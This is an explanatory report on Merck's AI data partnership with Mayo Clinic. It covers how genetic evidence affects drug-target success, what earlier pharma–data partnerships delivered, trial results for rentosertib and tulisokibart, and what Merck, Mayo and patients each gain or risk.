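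The error arises because non-carriers with mild colitis rarely have a reason to come to the centre. Adding more patients from the same centre would only make the false result look more certain. Statisticians call this error Berkson's bias, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1946 while working at the Mayo Clinic.

Merck could check a finding like this in data from the Mercy hospital chain, which presumably treats more local patients. If the variant seemed to protect people at Mayo but not at Mercy, the first explanation to consider would be how patients are referred to Mayo.

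### Testing for cause

To check whether a protein causes a disease or merely results from it, researchers can often use inherited variants, which people get largely at random. The method is called Mendelian randomization. In its simplest form, it divides one measured effect by another:

effect of protein on disease = effect of variant on disease / effect of variant on protein

If a variant raises the level of a protein by 0.5 units and the log odds of colitis by 0.1, the protein's estimated effect on the log odds is 0.2 per unit. Each extra unit of the protein would raise the odds by about 22%, since e^0.2 is about 1.22. The estimate is valid only if the variant affects the disease only through that protein. Referral can also distort the estimate, as the joint pain example shows.

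The last step before a drug programme is to block the protein in human cells or in animals and look for the expected effect. A good result makes the target more plausible but is still far from proof, because gut inflammation in a mouse is not the same disease as ulcerative colitis in a person.

### How much genetic support helps

The best estimate of the value of genetic evidence comes from *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses 29,476 target-disease pairs from a commercial database of drug programmes added since 2000, and 81,939 links between a gene and a disease or other trait. A pair had genetic support if the gene for its target was linked to the same disease or a very similar one, and 2,166 pairs (7.3%) did.

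They then compared how often pairs with and without support got from Phase 1 to the market:

relative success = (launched / entered Phase 1, with support) / (launched / entered Phase 1, without support)

Drug programs whose targets had genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to succeed in clinical development as those without it. The ratio was above 2 for every source of genetic evidence and reached 3.7 for genes that cause rare inherited diseases. It was also higher when researchers were more confident about which gene a variant acts through. In most fields, the benefit was largest in Phases 2 and 3 and smallest in Phase 1. This pattern makes the result more believable because it is what we would expect if better targets were the reason.

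The size of a variant's effect on the disease made no clear difference. This is plausible because a drug can block a protein almost completely, even when a common variant changes the protein's activity only slightly.

However, the study was retrospective. In most cases the genetic evidence appeared after the drug programme had begun, so the study did not test what happens when a company uses genetics to choose targets. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, tried to test this by checking whether genetic evidence predicted later successes, and found that it did for genes behind rare inherited diseases. The review *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* describes the benefit of using genetics to choose targets as still unclear and PCSK9 as an outlier.

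The 2.6 figure has two further limits. Minikel and colleagues count each pair once, however many drugs companies have tried for it, so the figure applies to ideas for drugs more than to individual drugs. They also ignore the direction of a drug's effect, so a pair counts as supported even if the drug blocks a protein that patients need more of.

With those reservations, the factor can be turned into a number of programmes per approval. About 7% of the pairs that have reached trials have genetic support. If p is the chance of approval without support and the average is Norstella's 6.7%, then:

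0.93 × p + 0.07 × 2.6 × p = 0.067

This gives a chance of approval of 6.0% without genetic support and 15.7% with it, or about 17 programmes per approval compared with 6. A company that raised the share of supported programmes from 7% to 50% would need about 9 programmes per approval, down from 15. The saving would be large even if genetic support raised the chance of approval by somewhat less than this.

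Drug companies have been slow to act on this. Only 4.8% of the pairs in active trials had genetic support, hardly more than the 4.2% among pairs that companies had abandoned. Part of the reason is that programmes that started from a genetic finding took an average of 13 years from the finding to the first trial, and 21 years to approval.

### Why the factor does not carry over to AI

The 2.6-fold advantage applies to targets with genetic support, whether or not an AI model chose them. A model may rank a target highly for other reasons, such as the gene being very active in diseased tissue or many papers mentioning it. If the model does rely on genetic evidence, a person could have used the same evidence without it, so any benefit from the model itself would have to be in addition to the 2.6-fold advantage.

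The factor of 2.6 also does not apply to every gene on a list of genetic findings, because it describes only targets that companies had already judged good enough for human trials. Minikel and colleagues looked at type 2 diabetes, where studies had linked 217 genes to the disease before 2020 and 645 more since then. One gene in the first group (0.46%) and two in the second (0.31%) were targets of marketed diabetes drugs with no stronger genetic evidence behind them, compared with four (21%) of 19 genes that cause rare inherited forms of diabetes or syndromes with diabetic features.

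AI-assisted drugs show a different pattern, with more success in Phase 1 but not in Phase 2. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies succeeded in Phase 1 over the latest three years, a far higher rate than at comparable companies without AI. In Phase 2, the AI-enabled programmes did no better. A cancer review, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, cites an earlier count with nearly 90% success in Phase 1 and about 40% in Phase 2, which was close to the historical Phase 2 average.

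Genetic support helps most in Phases 2 and 3, while AI has so far helped in Phase 1. This is probably because most of these programmes used AI to design a molecule for a well-known target. A well-designed molecule is less likely to be toxic or to leave the body too fast, which matters in Phase 1, but it can't make up for a bad target. Roland says that a smaller share of the programmes used AI to find the target, and that the whole group is relatively small.

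Learning whether AI picks better targets will take a long time. Researchers would need about 240 programmes with AI-chosen targets and 240 without to tell a Phase 2 success rate of 40% from one of 28% with the usual statistical confidence.

### What earlier partnerships delivered

Several drug companies have already paid for access to large collections of patient or consumer data. The closest precedent for the Mayo agreement is the partnership between the US company Regeneron and Geisinger, a hospital system in Pennsylvania. In 2014 they began sequencing the genes of Geisinger patients who volunteered and linking the results to their health records.

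In 2017, Regeneron's scientists reported that, among about 58,000 of these patients, those with a disabling variant in the gene ANGPTL3 had 41% lower odds of coronary artery disease. Regeneron's drug evinacumab, an antibody that blocks the protein made by this gene, won US approval in 2021 for a rare inherited form of very high cholesterol. Other geneticists had connected ANGPTL3 with low blood fats by 2010, and Regeneron was already working on the antibody when its partnership with Geisinger started, so the patient data strengthened the case for a drug that already existed.

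The gene HSD17B13 is a better example of a discovery. In 2018, Regeneron and Geisinger reported that people with a variant that disables the gene were less likely to develop chronic liver disease. The clue came from liver enzyme levels, which hospitals routinely measure in blood tests. Several companies have since tested drugs against HSD17B13 in people, but none has reached the market.

Amgen went further and bought its partner, deCODE, for $415 million in 2012. deCODE had genetic data on a large part of Iceland's population. Four years later, its scientists found that people with a rare variant in the gene ASGR1 had a 34% lower risk of coronary artery disease. Amgen made an antibody against the protein, but it didn't get beyond early trials. deCODE has perhaps been more useful for judging targets Amgen was already considering. One is lipoprotein(a), a particle in the blood that raises the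 risk of heart disease. Amgen has taken a drug against it into Phase 3 trials.

GSK bought a $300 million stake in the consumer genetics company 23andMe in 2018. 23andMe had DNA from millions of customers but knew about their health mainly from questionnaires. The two companies started dozens of programmes, and an antibody against the immune protein CD96 entered cancer trials in 2020. The deal has produced no approved medicine, and 23andMe stopped developing its own drugs in 2024.

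| Partnership | Start | Best-known targets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regeneron and Geisinger | 2014 | ANGPTL3, HSD17B13 | One approved drug, against a target already known; others tested in people |
| Amgen and deCODE | 2012 | ASGR1, lipoprotein(a) | One drug stopped early, one in Phase 3 |
| GSK and 23andMe | 2018 | CD96 | Cancer trials, no approved drug |

These three large deals have done little so far to produce new medicines. Even the oldest is younger than the 21 years that such programmes have typically needed, so it would be unfair to call them failures. But their results suggest that patient data are more likely to help a company choose between targets it already knows than to help it find a new one.

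All three partnerships depended on genetics. They used a great deal of computing, but their evidence came from comparing people with and without a genetic variant, mostly using conventional statistics. They are therefore precedents for using Mayo's genetic data, but offer little evidence about Merck's AI models. Regeneron also sequenced Geisinger's volunteers in a consistent way, an advantage Merck may not have at Mayo.

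Merck has bought access to hospital data before. Buntz reports that it invested $10 million in Culmination Bio in 2023. Culmination manages more than 40 years of records and over 5 million samples from the hospital system Intermountain Health, and in 2024 Merck began using them for research on autoimmune diseases. Merck also belongs to a group of companies paying to sequence 250,000 genomes from patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Merck does not appear to have announced a drug target from either project.

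### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of unknown cause that gradually scars the lungs. Approved drugs slow the scarring but don't reverse it. The biotech company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team chose TNIK as a drug target. Their software, PandaOmics, combined molecular data from patients' tissue with maps of how proteins interact and text from papers, grant applications and clinical trials. It scored possible targets in several ways and merged the scores into a ranking. TNIK ranked first after the team limited the search to kinases, a family of proteins that chemists know how to block, and filtered for targets that were new and could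 be targeted with a small molecule.

The AI's choice was therefore narrower than "AI-discovered target" suggests. People had decided to look for a kinase, and earlier research had already tied TNIK to several biological pathways that drive scarring. The new idea was to block TNIK to treat this disease.

Insilico had tested its method by training it on older data and checking whether it could predict which targets drug companies would later take up. This measures how well the software predicts the companies' choices, which can include targets that later fail.

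The team then lowered TNIK levels in human lung cells, designed molecules to block it and tested the best one, rentosertib, in mice and rats. Getting from the target to a drug candidate took only about 18 months. At higher concentrations, rentosertib also blocks some other kinases involved in scarring, including a receptor for TGF-β, one of the main signals that cause scarring, so if the drug works in patients, blocking TNIK may be only part of the reason.

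The first trial in patients was a Phase 2a study, a small early version of Phase 2, at 22 sites in China. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) report the results in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. They randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew who received which treatment.

| Group | Patients | At least one adverse event |
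|---|---|---|
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 72.2% |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 83.3% |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 83.3% |
| Placebo | 17 | 70.6% |

The trial mainly tested safety, with adverse events as its primary endpoint. Their rates were similar between the groups, but with groups this small, only a very large difference would have been detectable. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

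Attention focused on a secondary result. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath, rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the group that took 60 mg once a day (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by an average of 20.3 ml in the placebo group (−116.1 to 75.6).

The difference is about 119 ml. If the two groups are treated as independent, the published intervals imply a 95% interval for the difference of roughly −10 to 250 ml. This narrowly includes zero, so chance could explain the difference. The measurement is also noisy. In two patients, readings changed by more than 600 ml between screening and the start of treatment, according to *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico's own account of the trial. Roughly half of the patients were also taking one of the standard drugs, and the groups were too small to show whether this affected the results.

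Other small trials have had similar results. Pulmonary Fibrosis News' *Oral therapy GRI-0621 boosts lung function, repairs tissue in IPF* describes a 12-week trial of an unrelated drug in 35 patients, in which lung capacity rose by 99 ml relative to placebo. Either both drugs are very promising, or gains of this size are easy to get in trials of a few dozen people.

Some biological evidence supports the first reading. Blood levels of a protein involved in making collagen, the main material of scars, fell most in the patients on 60 mg once a day, and patients with larger falls tended to have better lung function. But this was an exploratory analysis, and it doesn't show that the drug worked by blocking TNIK.

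The Phase 3 trial of rentosertib should settle whether the drug works. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had dosed the first patient. The design is much stronger than in Phase 2a. GeneOnline reports that 320 patients at 47 centres in China will take rentosertib or a placebo once a day for 52 weeks, and that the primary endpoint is the yearly rate of decline in lung capacity. A separate Phase 2a trial in the United States, with a planned 60 patients, could show whether the drug behaves similarly outside China.

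Even a clear Phase 3 success would be weak evidence for AI-chosen targets in general, because more than half of all drugs that enter Phase 3 succeed there. A failure would be just as hard to interpret, since the target, the molecule or the dose could have caused it.

The answer is also some years away. In Phase 2a, the 22 sites enrolled 71 patients in nine months. If the 47 centres enrol patients at the same rate per site, they will need about 19 months to reach 320, and the last patient will finish treatment in the spring of 2029.

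## Why start with bowel disease, eczema and multiple sclerosis?

Merck and Mayo call all three "high-need" areas and say that combining several kinds of data could lead to "more effective and tailored therapies". Both reasons are fair, but they apply equally to lupus and rheumatoid arthritis, and the partners give no separate reason for each disease. The need is probably greatest in progressive multiple sclerosis. Mayo's data should be most useful in inflammatory bowel disease, where doctors routinely take tissue samples and Merck already has a drug in Phase 3.

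All three diseases involve the immune system and usually last for decades. Existing drugs for each help only some patients, and doctors can rarely tell in advance who will benefit, so "tailored" treatment is attractive. Suppose two drugs each bring 30% of patients into remission. If they work in entirely different people, a perfect test for choosing between them would raise the remission rate to 60% without any new drug. If they work in the same people, the test wouldn't help, and the other 70% would need a drug with a new target. Records of patients who have tried several drugs in turn could show which case is closer to the truth.

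### What present bowel disease drugs achieve

In inflammatory bowel disease, the immune system keeps attacking the gut, apparently in response to bacteria that healthy people tolerate. Ulcerative colitis affects the inner lining of the colon. Crohn's disease can appear anywhere in the digestive tract and goes deeper into the wall, where scars may narrow the gut until a surgeon has to remove a section. Researchers have linked more than 200 regions of the genome to the two diseases, so patients with the same diagnosis may have become ill for different reasons.

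Most of the newer drugs block an inflammatory signal or keep immune cells out of the gut. *Tulisokibart* (Axenfeld and Al Kazzi, 2025) gives a one-year remission rate of about 40% for most treatments, but that figure comes from a 2011 review that predates many drugs now in use.

Newer results are not obviously better. Mirikizumab blocks interleukin-23, a signal that sustains gut inflammation. Schreiber (2026) reports in *Reaching Comprehensive Disease Control in UC, With Stefan Schreiber, MD* that 27.7% of ulcerative colitis patients on the drug met a demanding target called comprehensive disease control after a year, compared with 14.0% of those who switched to a placebo. The rate was 30.0% among patients for whom no earlier biologic drug had failed, and Schreiber described this as one in three having their disease "completely shut down".

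That is too optimistic, because everyone in this comparison had already responded to a first course of mirikizumab. Only about 64% of patients responded in the first of the two trials, and 27.7% of that group is about 18% of the people who start the drug.

A hospital like Mayo can add a good deal to research on bowel disease. During endoscopy, doctors often take small pieces of the bowel lining, so many patients have images and tissue from several points in their illness. Their records also show when they changed drugs or had surgery. Mayo doctors devised the usual trial measure for ulcerative colitis, the Mayo score, in the 1980s. It combines stool frequency, bleeding and the appearance of the bowel. However, ordinary records rarely include the daily symptom diaries that trials use. Stored tissue is also often preserved in wax, while single-cell RNA sequencing works best on fresh or frozen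 samples. TEDDY's Crohn's disease test had cells from only 16 people, so even a few hundred new samples would be a large improvement.

### Tulisokibart and its genetic test

Merck acquired tulisokibart, its main drug for bowel disease, when it bought Prometheus Biosciences for $10.8 billion in 2023, according to *Targeting the TL1A pathway in inflammatory bowel disease*. Prometheus Biosciences (2022) described its research platform as machine learning combined with one of the world's largest collections of gastrointestinal data. Merck has therefore already bought something similar to what it now hopes to do with Mayo.

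TL1A, the protein that tulisokibart blocks, strengthens the response of T cells and activates the cells that make scar tissue. Variants in the genes for TL1A and its receptor affect the risk of bowel disease, so genetic evidence supports targeting the protein. Researchers in Japan, not Prometheus, discovered the link, having connected the TL1A gene with Crohn's disease by 2005. Prometheus's more original idea was a genetic test for people prone to make too much TL1A, who might benefit most from blocking it.

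Sands (2024) reports results for the drug and the test from ARTEMIS-UC, a Phase 2 trial in 14 countries. All the patients had moderate to severe ulcerative colitis, and either earlier treatment had failed to control it or they could not come off steroids. Researchers randomly assigned them to 12 weeks of tulisokibart or a placebo. Cohort 1 included patients regardless of their test result, while cohort 2 included only those who tested positive. For the main analysis of the test, the researchers pooled all the patients from both cohorts who tested positive.

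| Patients | Number | Remission on tulisokibart | Remission on placebo | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of cohort 1 | 135 | 26% | 1% | 25 (14 to 37) |
| Positive test, both cohorts | 75 | 32% | 11% | 21 (2 to 38) |

The drug clearly worked, but selecting patients by the test did not increase its advantage over the placebo. The remission rate on the drug was higher among patients who tested positive (32% against 26%), but so was the rate on the placebo. Sands concludes that the trial provides no evidence that the test identified patients more likely to respond to the drug.

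Earlier results had looked better. In December 2022, Prometheus Biosciences reported that among the 32 test-positive patients in cohort 1, the remission rate was 37.5 percentage points higher on tulisokibart than on placebo. If half of them took the drug, that is six more remissions among the 16 patients on tulisokibart than among the 16 on placebo. In the final pooled data, 12 of 38 patients on the drug and 4 of 37 on placebo were in remission, a difference of eight. So the 43 new patients in cohort 2 added a difference of only two, or about 8 percentage points. The early result was based on too few people, and most of the test's apparent benefit disappeared when new patients were added.

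This doesn't prove the test useless. Among the test-positive patients, 74% of those on tulisokibart had the worst endoscopy score at the start, compared with 59% on placebo, which may have put the drug at a disadvantage. Axenfeld and Al Kazzi call the result for the test negative, but they also warn about the small numbers and the loss of randomisation. Patients were still randomly assigned to the drug or placebo within each cohort, so the weakness is in comparing one cohort with the other.

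A fairer comparison uses only cohort 1, where the drug's advantage over placebo was 37.5 points in patients who tested positive and, by subtraction, about 21 points in the other 103. The margin of error on that 16-point gap is more than 25 points either way, so the test could be very helpful or no help at all.

Testing whether the drug works better in people with a positive test would take a large trial. Suppose 5% of patients on placebo go into remission, whatever their test result, and the drug raises that rate by 30 percentage points in people who test positive and 20 points in everyone else. If about a quarter of patients test positive, as in cohort 1, a trial with equal numbers on drug and placebo would need about 2,300 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This suggests that finding treatment groups in hospital records will be hard, especially since patients there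 aren't assigned drugs at random.

Even if the test works, it might not be worth using to restrict the drug. If patients who test negative still gain 21 points, doctors would have little reason to withhold the drug from them, and Merck would have even less reason to give up three quarters of its market.

The Crohn's disease data show another danger, which is that a formula for predicting who will respond may appear to work by chance. Prometheus tested tulisokibart in 55 patients without a placebo group, and its original formula was of little help. An alternative formula picked out 20 patients, of whom nine (45%) had an endoscopic response, compared with 13 of 50 overall (26%). The company said this validated its genetic markers. But a team that tries ten independent, useless formulas has a 40% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% significance test. Prometheus did not report how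 many it tried, so the alternative formula needs a test in new patients. Merck would also need to test any formula it derives from Mayo's records in new patients, because those records offer far more ways to divide people up.

*Biologic and small-molecule therapies for inflammatory bowel disease*, a 2026 review, describes ARTEMIS-UC more favourably, as the first demonstration in bowel disease that a trial can use a genetic marker to enrich its population. The trial did show that recruiting this way is feasible. However, the review presents the pooled figures of 32% and 11% as results for cohort 2 alone. It also acknowledges that the test's clinical value has yet to be established.

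### Where the drug stands

The Phase 3 programme could provide more evidence about the test. Its registry entry, *A Study to Evaluate Efficacy and Safety of Tulisokibart (MK-7240)* (2023), describes two studies planned to enrol 1,020 patients in total, and lists remission at 12 and 52 weeks as separate outcomes for people with a positive test. On the assumptions above, a trial of that size could reliably detect a gap of about 15 points between the two groups, but not one of 10.

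The success Merck reported in June was in the smaller study, which covers only the first 12 weeks of treatment. BioSpace's *Merck posts encouraging phase 3 ulcerative colitis data but Roche challenge looms* reports that Merck gave no percentages but promised to present them at a medical congress. Merck does not appear to have published the percentages or any Phase 3 result for the genetic test by early December.

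Tulisokibart may turn out to be another good option rather than a breakthrough. Its advantage in Phase 2 was 25 points, compared with 23 for Roche's afimkibart, another TL1A antibody, in a trial that BioSpace cites. ReachMD's *Subcutaneous Guselkumab Meets Week 12 Endpoint In Ulcerative Colitis* (2026) reports a 21-point advantage for guselkumab, which blocks interleukin-23. The trials enrolled different patients, so the order means little, but the three results are close.

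In Sands, tulisokibart's advantage was 22 points in patients who had already tried an advanced drug and 28 points in those who had not. This is encouraging for tailored treatment, because if every drug worked in the same people, patients who had failed on other drugs should have gained much less.

Merck is also running Phase 3 studies in Crohn's disease, according to pharmaphorum's *MSD's TL1A drug tulisokibart delivers in pivotal IBD trial*. TL1A is an interesting target there because it plays a role in scarring, which causes much of the lasting damage and which drugs that target inflammation do little to reverse.

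### Mutations that arise in the gut

In March 2026, about five weeks after announcing the Mayo agreement, Merck hired the biotech company Quotient Therapeutics to look for new bowel disease targets. Merck pays $20 million upfront, and later payments tied to success could bring the total to $2.2 billion, according to Goodwin (2026), the law firm that advised Quotient.

Quotient Therapeutics studies somatic mutations, the DNA changes that cells acquire during a person's life. When a stem cell in the gut lining acquires a mutation that helps it survive inflammation, its descendants can take over a patch of tissue. Finding the same gene mutated in many separate patches suggests that the gene matters. For example, if 1,000 patches each had one damaged gene, chosen at random from 20,000 equally vulnerable genes, each gene would be hit an average of 0.05 times. The chance that at least one gene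 would be hit five or more times is about 1 in 20,000, so a gene hit that often would be well worth studying.

This approach avoids some of the problems with patient records. A mutated patch of tissue and the normal patch beside it share the same inherited genes, diet and drugs, so none of these can explain a difference between them. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Quotient Therapeutics Enters Research Collaboration with Merck to Discover Drug Targets* (2026) describes searching inflamed gut tissue for harmful and protective groups of cells.

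But what helps a cell survive may not help the patient. In 2020, teams in Japan and Britain found that patches of colon in people with ulcerative colitis often had mutations affecting the response to interleukin-17, an inflammatory signal. These mutations don't necessarily mean that a drug should block interleukin-17. Researchers had already tried that in Crohn's disease with the antibody secukinumab, and patients on it did worse than those on placebo.

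Merck and Quotient have not said whether any of the tissue will come from Mayo. The two projects would complement each other, since Quotient could find a gene and Mayo's records might show what happens to people who inherit variants in that gene. Merck is not relying on Mayo alone for its next bowel disease target.

### Atopic dermatitis

People with atopic dermatitis have a weak skin barrier and an overactive immune response, and each makes the other worse. Some inherit a faulty gene for filaggrin, a protein that helps seal the skin. Immune cells release interleukin-4 and interleukin-13, which inflame the skin and weaken the barrier. Scratching adds to the damage.

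Dupilumab, the best-known modern eczema drug, blocks both signals. In its two main trials, 36% to 38% of adults had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 8% to 10% on placebo. In similar trials of upadacitinib, a pill that acts on several immune signals at once, 52% to 62% of patients on the higher dose had the same result. Pills of this type carry US warnings about serious infections, blood clots and cancer, so many doctors prefer to try something else first. A safer drug that worked as well would be valuable, but people with eczema have better options than people with progressive multiple sclerosis.

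Eczema patients differ in their age at onset, their filaggrin genes and which immune signals dominate. For instance, studies have found that Asian patients have more interleukin-17 activity in their skin, on average, than white American patients. Researchers hope to use such differences to define subtypes that predict which drug will work, but the groups overlap and a patient's skin can change over time.

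Skin is the easiest of the three tissues to sample. A doctor can remove a plug a few millimetres wide, or press adhesive tape on the skin and peel off the outermost cells. Tape is nearly painless, so researchers can sample the same spot before and during treatment, but it misses many of the deeper immune cells. They can also compare inflamed and normal skin from the same person on the same day.

Mayo may still have few useful samples in storage, because doctors usually diagnose eczema by looking at it. They tend to take a biopsy when they suspect something else, so an archive would contain too many unusual cases. Outcomes are also hard to judge from the records. Trials score the redness, thickness and extent of the rash, but a busy clinic may record only "improved", and a prescription for a cream doesn't show whether the patient used it. Photographs could help if Mayo took them in a consistent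 way. For eczema, Merck would probably get more from new samples collected through Orchestrate than from old records.

Merck does not appear to have announced a drug candidate for atopic dermatitis in people. In September, Merck (2026) described tulisokibart's success in hidradenitis suppurativa as the first positive Phase 2 result for a TL1A antibody in dermatology. But that disease causes deep, painful lumps and tunnels under the skin, and success in treating it is weak evidence that the drug would work for eczema.

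### Multiple sclerosis

Most people with multiple sclerosis first have relapses, in which immune cells enter the brain or spinal cord and cause new damage. Symptoms such as blurred vision or a weak leg appear over days and then partly or fully go away. Many of these patients later get steadily worse without clear relapses (secondary progressive disease). Another 10% to 15% of people with the disease get steadily worse from the start (primary progressive disease).

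Drugs are good at preventing relapses in multiple sclerosis. In two trials, patients on ocrelizumab, which removes certain immune cells from the blood, averaged about 0.16 relapses a year, compared with 0.29 on the older drug interferon beta. Progression is much harder to stop. In the trial that led to ocrelizumab's approval for primary progressive disease, 33% of patients on the drug had a confirmed increase in disability, compared with 39% on placebo.

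One likely reason is that much of the damage in progressive disease comes from inflammation already inside the brain, which drugs that act on cells in the blood hardly reach. This is hard to test because doctors can't take brain tissue from patients every few months. They biopsy the brain mostly when they suspect a tumour or another disease, so biopsies come from unusual cases. Autopsy tissue usually comes from people who had the disease for decades, and the process that started it may have ended long before they died.

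Mayo has more experience than most hospitals with brain tissue from people with multiple sclerosis. In 2000, its neurologist Claudia Lucchinetti and colleagues examined 51 biopsies and 32 autopsies and described four patterns of damage, which suggested that different patients might need different treatments. Other pathologists have argued that some of the patterns are stages of one process. Mayo Clinic Platform lists a brain bank, but neither Mayo nor Merck has said whether Merck can use samples or data from it.

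Mayo has also succeeded in dividing up a diagnosis. Many doctors once regarded neuromyelitis optica, which attacks the optic nerves and spinal cord, as a form of multiple sclerosis. In 2004, Vanda Lennon of Mayo and her colleagues found an antibody in patients' blood that distinguishes the two. Several drugs are now approved specifically for neuromyelitis optica, and doctors know to avoid some multiple sclerosis drugs that can make it worse. This is the best precedent for what Merck and Mayo want to do, though the discovery came from laboratory work on one antibody, without AI.

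In living patients, researchers have to rely on scans instead of tissue. MRI shows new areas of damage, the gradual loss of brain volume and, with suitable settings, older areas that are still inflamed at the edge. Blood tests can measure a protein that leaks from damaged nerve fibres. Combined with 15 or 20 years of notes, the scans and blood tests might show which early signs precede progression. The value of Mayo's data for this disease therefore depends heavily on whether Merck can use head scans, which the Platform excluded from its general service in 2025. Scanners also change over such a long period, and a model can easily misclassify the effect of a new machine as a change in the brain.

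Lobo mentions no Merck drug for multiple sclerosis in *M&M*, a news report for people with the disease, and Merck does not appear to have announced trials of such a drug.

### Where a result could come soonest

| | Inflammatory bowel disease | Atopic dermatitis | Multiple sclerosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue | Doctors often take it during endoscopy | Very easy to take, but archives are probably small | Brain tissue is rarely available during life |
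| Outcomes in ordinary records | Fairly good: endoscopy, surgery, changes of drug | Patchy: few severity scores | Good for relapses and scans, patchy for slow disability |
| Time to the main result in a large trial | 12 weeks for first remission, a year for lasting remission | About 16 weeks | About 2 years, often longer in progressive disease |
| Merck's most advanced drug for people | Tulisokibart, in Phase 3 | None announced, as far as is known | None announced, as far as is known |

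Bowel disease is the best starting point of the three by almost every measure, and the earliest useful result would probably concern existing drugs. Merck could use Mayo's records to look for features that distinguish patients who do well on an interleukin-23 blocker from those who do well on a TNF blocker, then check those features at another hospital. That would need no new molecule and might take a year or two. The records can't yet be used this way for tulisokibart, because hardly anyone outside a trial has taken it. If regulators approve the drug, Mayo's doctors could start prescribing it, and researchers could gradually use the hospital's records to test the genetic markers again.

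Developing a drug for a new target would take much longer in any of the three diseases, because short trials save time only at the end of development. In progressive multiple sclerosis, the most useful early result might be a better way to measure the disease rather than a new target. The ocrelizumab trial needed 732 patients and at least 120 weeks to show the drug's modest benefit. If scans and blood tests six months into a trial could reliably predict later disability, companies could test many more ideas.

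## What do Merck, Mayo Clinic and the patients each gain or risk?

Merck may choose better drugs to develop, but too late to help with the biggest threat to its income, the loss of patent protection for its cancer drug Keytruda around 2028. Mayo gets revenue and a stronger position in the market for health data, but it risks losing the trust of the patients whose data it shares. Those patients may eventually get better medicines, but they bear a small privacy risk now. Nobody has announced any payment to them, and Mayo gives them no clear way to keep their de-identified records out.

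### Merck after Keytruda

Keytruda brings in close to half of Merck's revenue, and its sales still grew about 7.5% in 2025 (Buntz, 2026, *Merck’s $1 billion Google pact to provide backbone for AI projects*). Once Keytruda's exclusivity ends, other companies can sell near-copies, and the price usually falls.

The Mayo agreement can't replace Keytruda's sales in time. If Merck found a new target in Mayo's records in 2027, the resulting drug would probably not reach the market before the late 2030s. To replace the sales sooner, Merck has been buying companies with drugs further along in development, such as Verona Pharma, which already had a lung drug on the market when Merck bought the company for about $10 billion in 2025. Mayo's records could help earlier only with drugs Merck is already testing, for example by helping it choose which patients to enrol.

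Even a small improvement in Merck's choice of targets could justify the cost. Suppose Mayo's data raise the chance of approval for each of five new drugs from 6.7%, the recent industry average, to 8%. Merck could then expect 0.065 more approvals. If an approved drug is worth $5 billion at launch, the expected gain is $325 million, or about $150 million today if launch is ten years away and Merck discounts at 8% a year.

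But Merck would struggle to tell whether the data was worth the price. In this example, the chance of at least one approval rises only from 29% to 34%, so the most likely result is still no approved drug. A bad lead from the data could also cost Merck more than the data did, because Merck would have to pay for the trials that showed the lead was wrong.

### What Merck's other AI partners supply

Merck signed several other AI agreements in 2026, and most of them cover steps in drug development that Mayo's data don't.

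| Partner | Announced | What the partner supplies | Published value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempus | March | Precision medicine and biomarker research in cancer | None found |
| Google Cloud | April | Computing, Gemini software and engineers who work alongside Merck's staff | Up to $1 billion over a decade or more |
| Protillion | June | A drug design platform and new data | Up to $510 million |
| Isomorphic Labs | November | Designs for small molecules against one cancer target | Upfront sum undisclosed |

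Tempus is the most similar to Mayo because it also has patient data. It sequences tumours for cancer doctors and links the results to medical records, so molecular measurements are central to its business, whereas the number of Mayo patients with such measurements is unknown. However, Tempus is of little use for eczema or bowel disease.

Protillion and Isomorphic Labs work on a later stage of drug discovery. Mayo's records might suggest that a protein is worth blocking, but they can't show which molecule would block it. In the Isomorphic deal, Merck provides the data and Isomorphic runs its design software on them. Morningstar reports that Isomorphic can earn milestone payments and royalties, and may help pay for development in return for higher royalties. If Mayo has similar terms, it could make far more from one successful drug than from years of fees.

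Google supplies Merck with general tools for research, manufacturing, sales and regulatory work. Some benefits of such tools are quick and easy to measure. By June 2025, Merck said its own text-generating AI had cut the average working time needed to draft a clinical study report from 180 hours to 80, according to Buntz. It will be harder to tell whether Mayo's data have improved Merck's choice of drug targets. Google also hosts Mayo's records, but its contract with Merck doesn't give Merck another way to access them.

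Mayo adds long medical histories of people with immune diseases to this group. Merck also has other sources for immune disease research. It has used Intermountain Health's records and samples for autoimmune research since 2024, and it has hired Quotient to look for bowel disease targets in gut tissue. If the Mayo project fails, Merck will still have many others.

### What Mayo earns

By June 2020, Mayo had made less than $5 million from 16 deals with technology companies over two years, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How Mayo Clinic manages patient data privacy, consent in licensing deals*. This appears to be the only total Mayo has given for its data income. It averages about $300,000 per deal at most, and is less than 0.04% of the $13 billion that Mayo took in each year.

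Mayo had not yet launched Orchestrate and has grown a great deal since. Its 2025 revenue was about $21.5 billion, according to the court complaint described in DHInsights' *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Mayo Clinic’s AI puts patient data, safety at risk* (2026). Even if income from data had risen to $100 million a year, it would be less than 0.5% of that revenue.

Mayo's return includes company shares as well as cash. Its executives described the 2020 deals as investments in creating products with private firms. Mayo invested in nference, its de-identification partner, and in 2021 the two founded Anumana, which develops software to detect heart disease from electrocardiograms. A $5 million total for cash receipts could leave out most of the value of such shares.

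Mayo's stake in nference also creates a conflict of interest. Mayo decides whether nference's software hides patients' identities well enough, and it benefits as a shareholder if more drug companies use the data. It helps that in 2020 Mayo was using an outside expert, at Vanderbilt University, to make sure that data used by its investment arm were properly de-identified.

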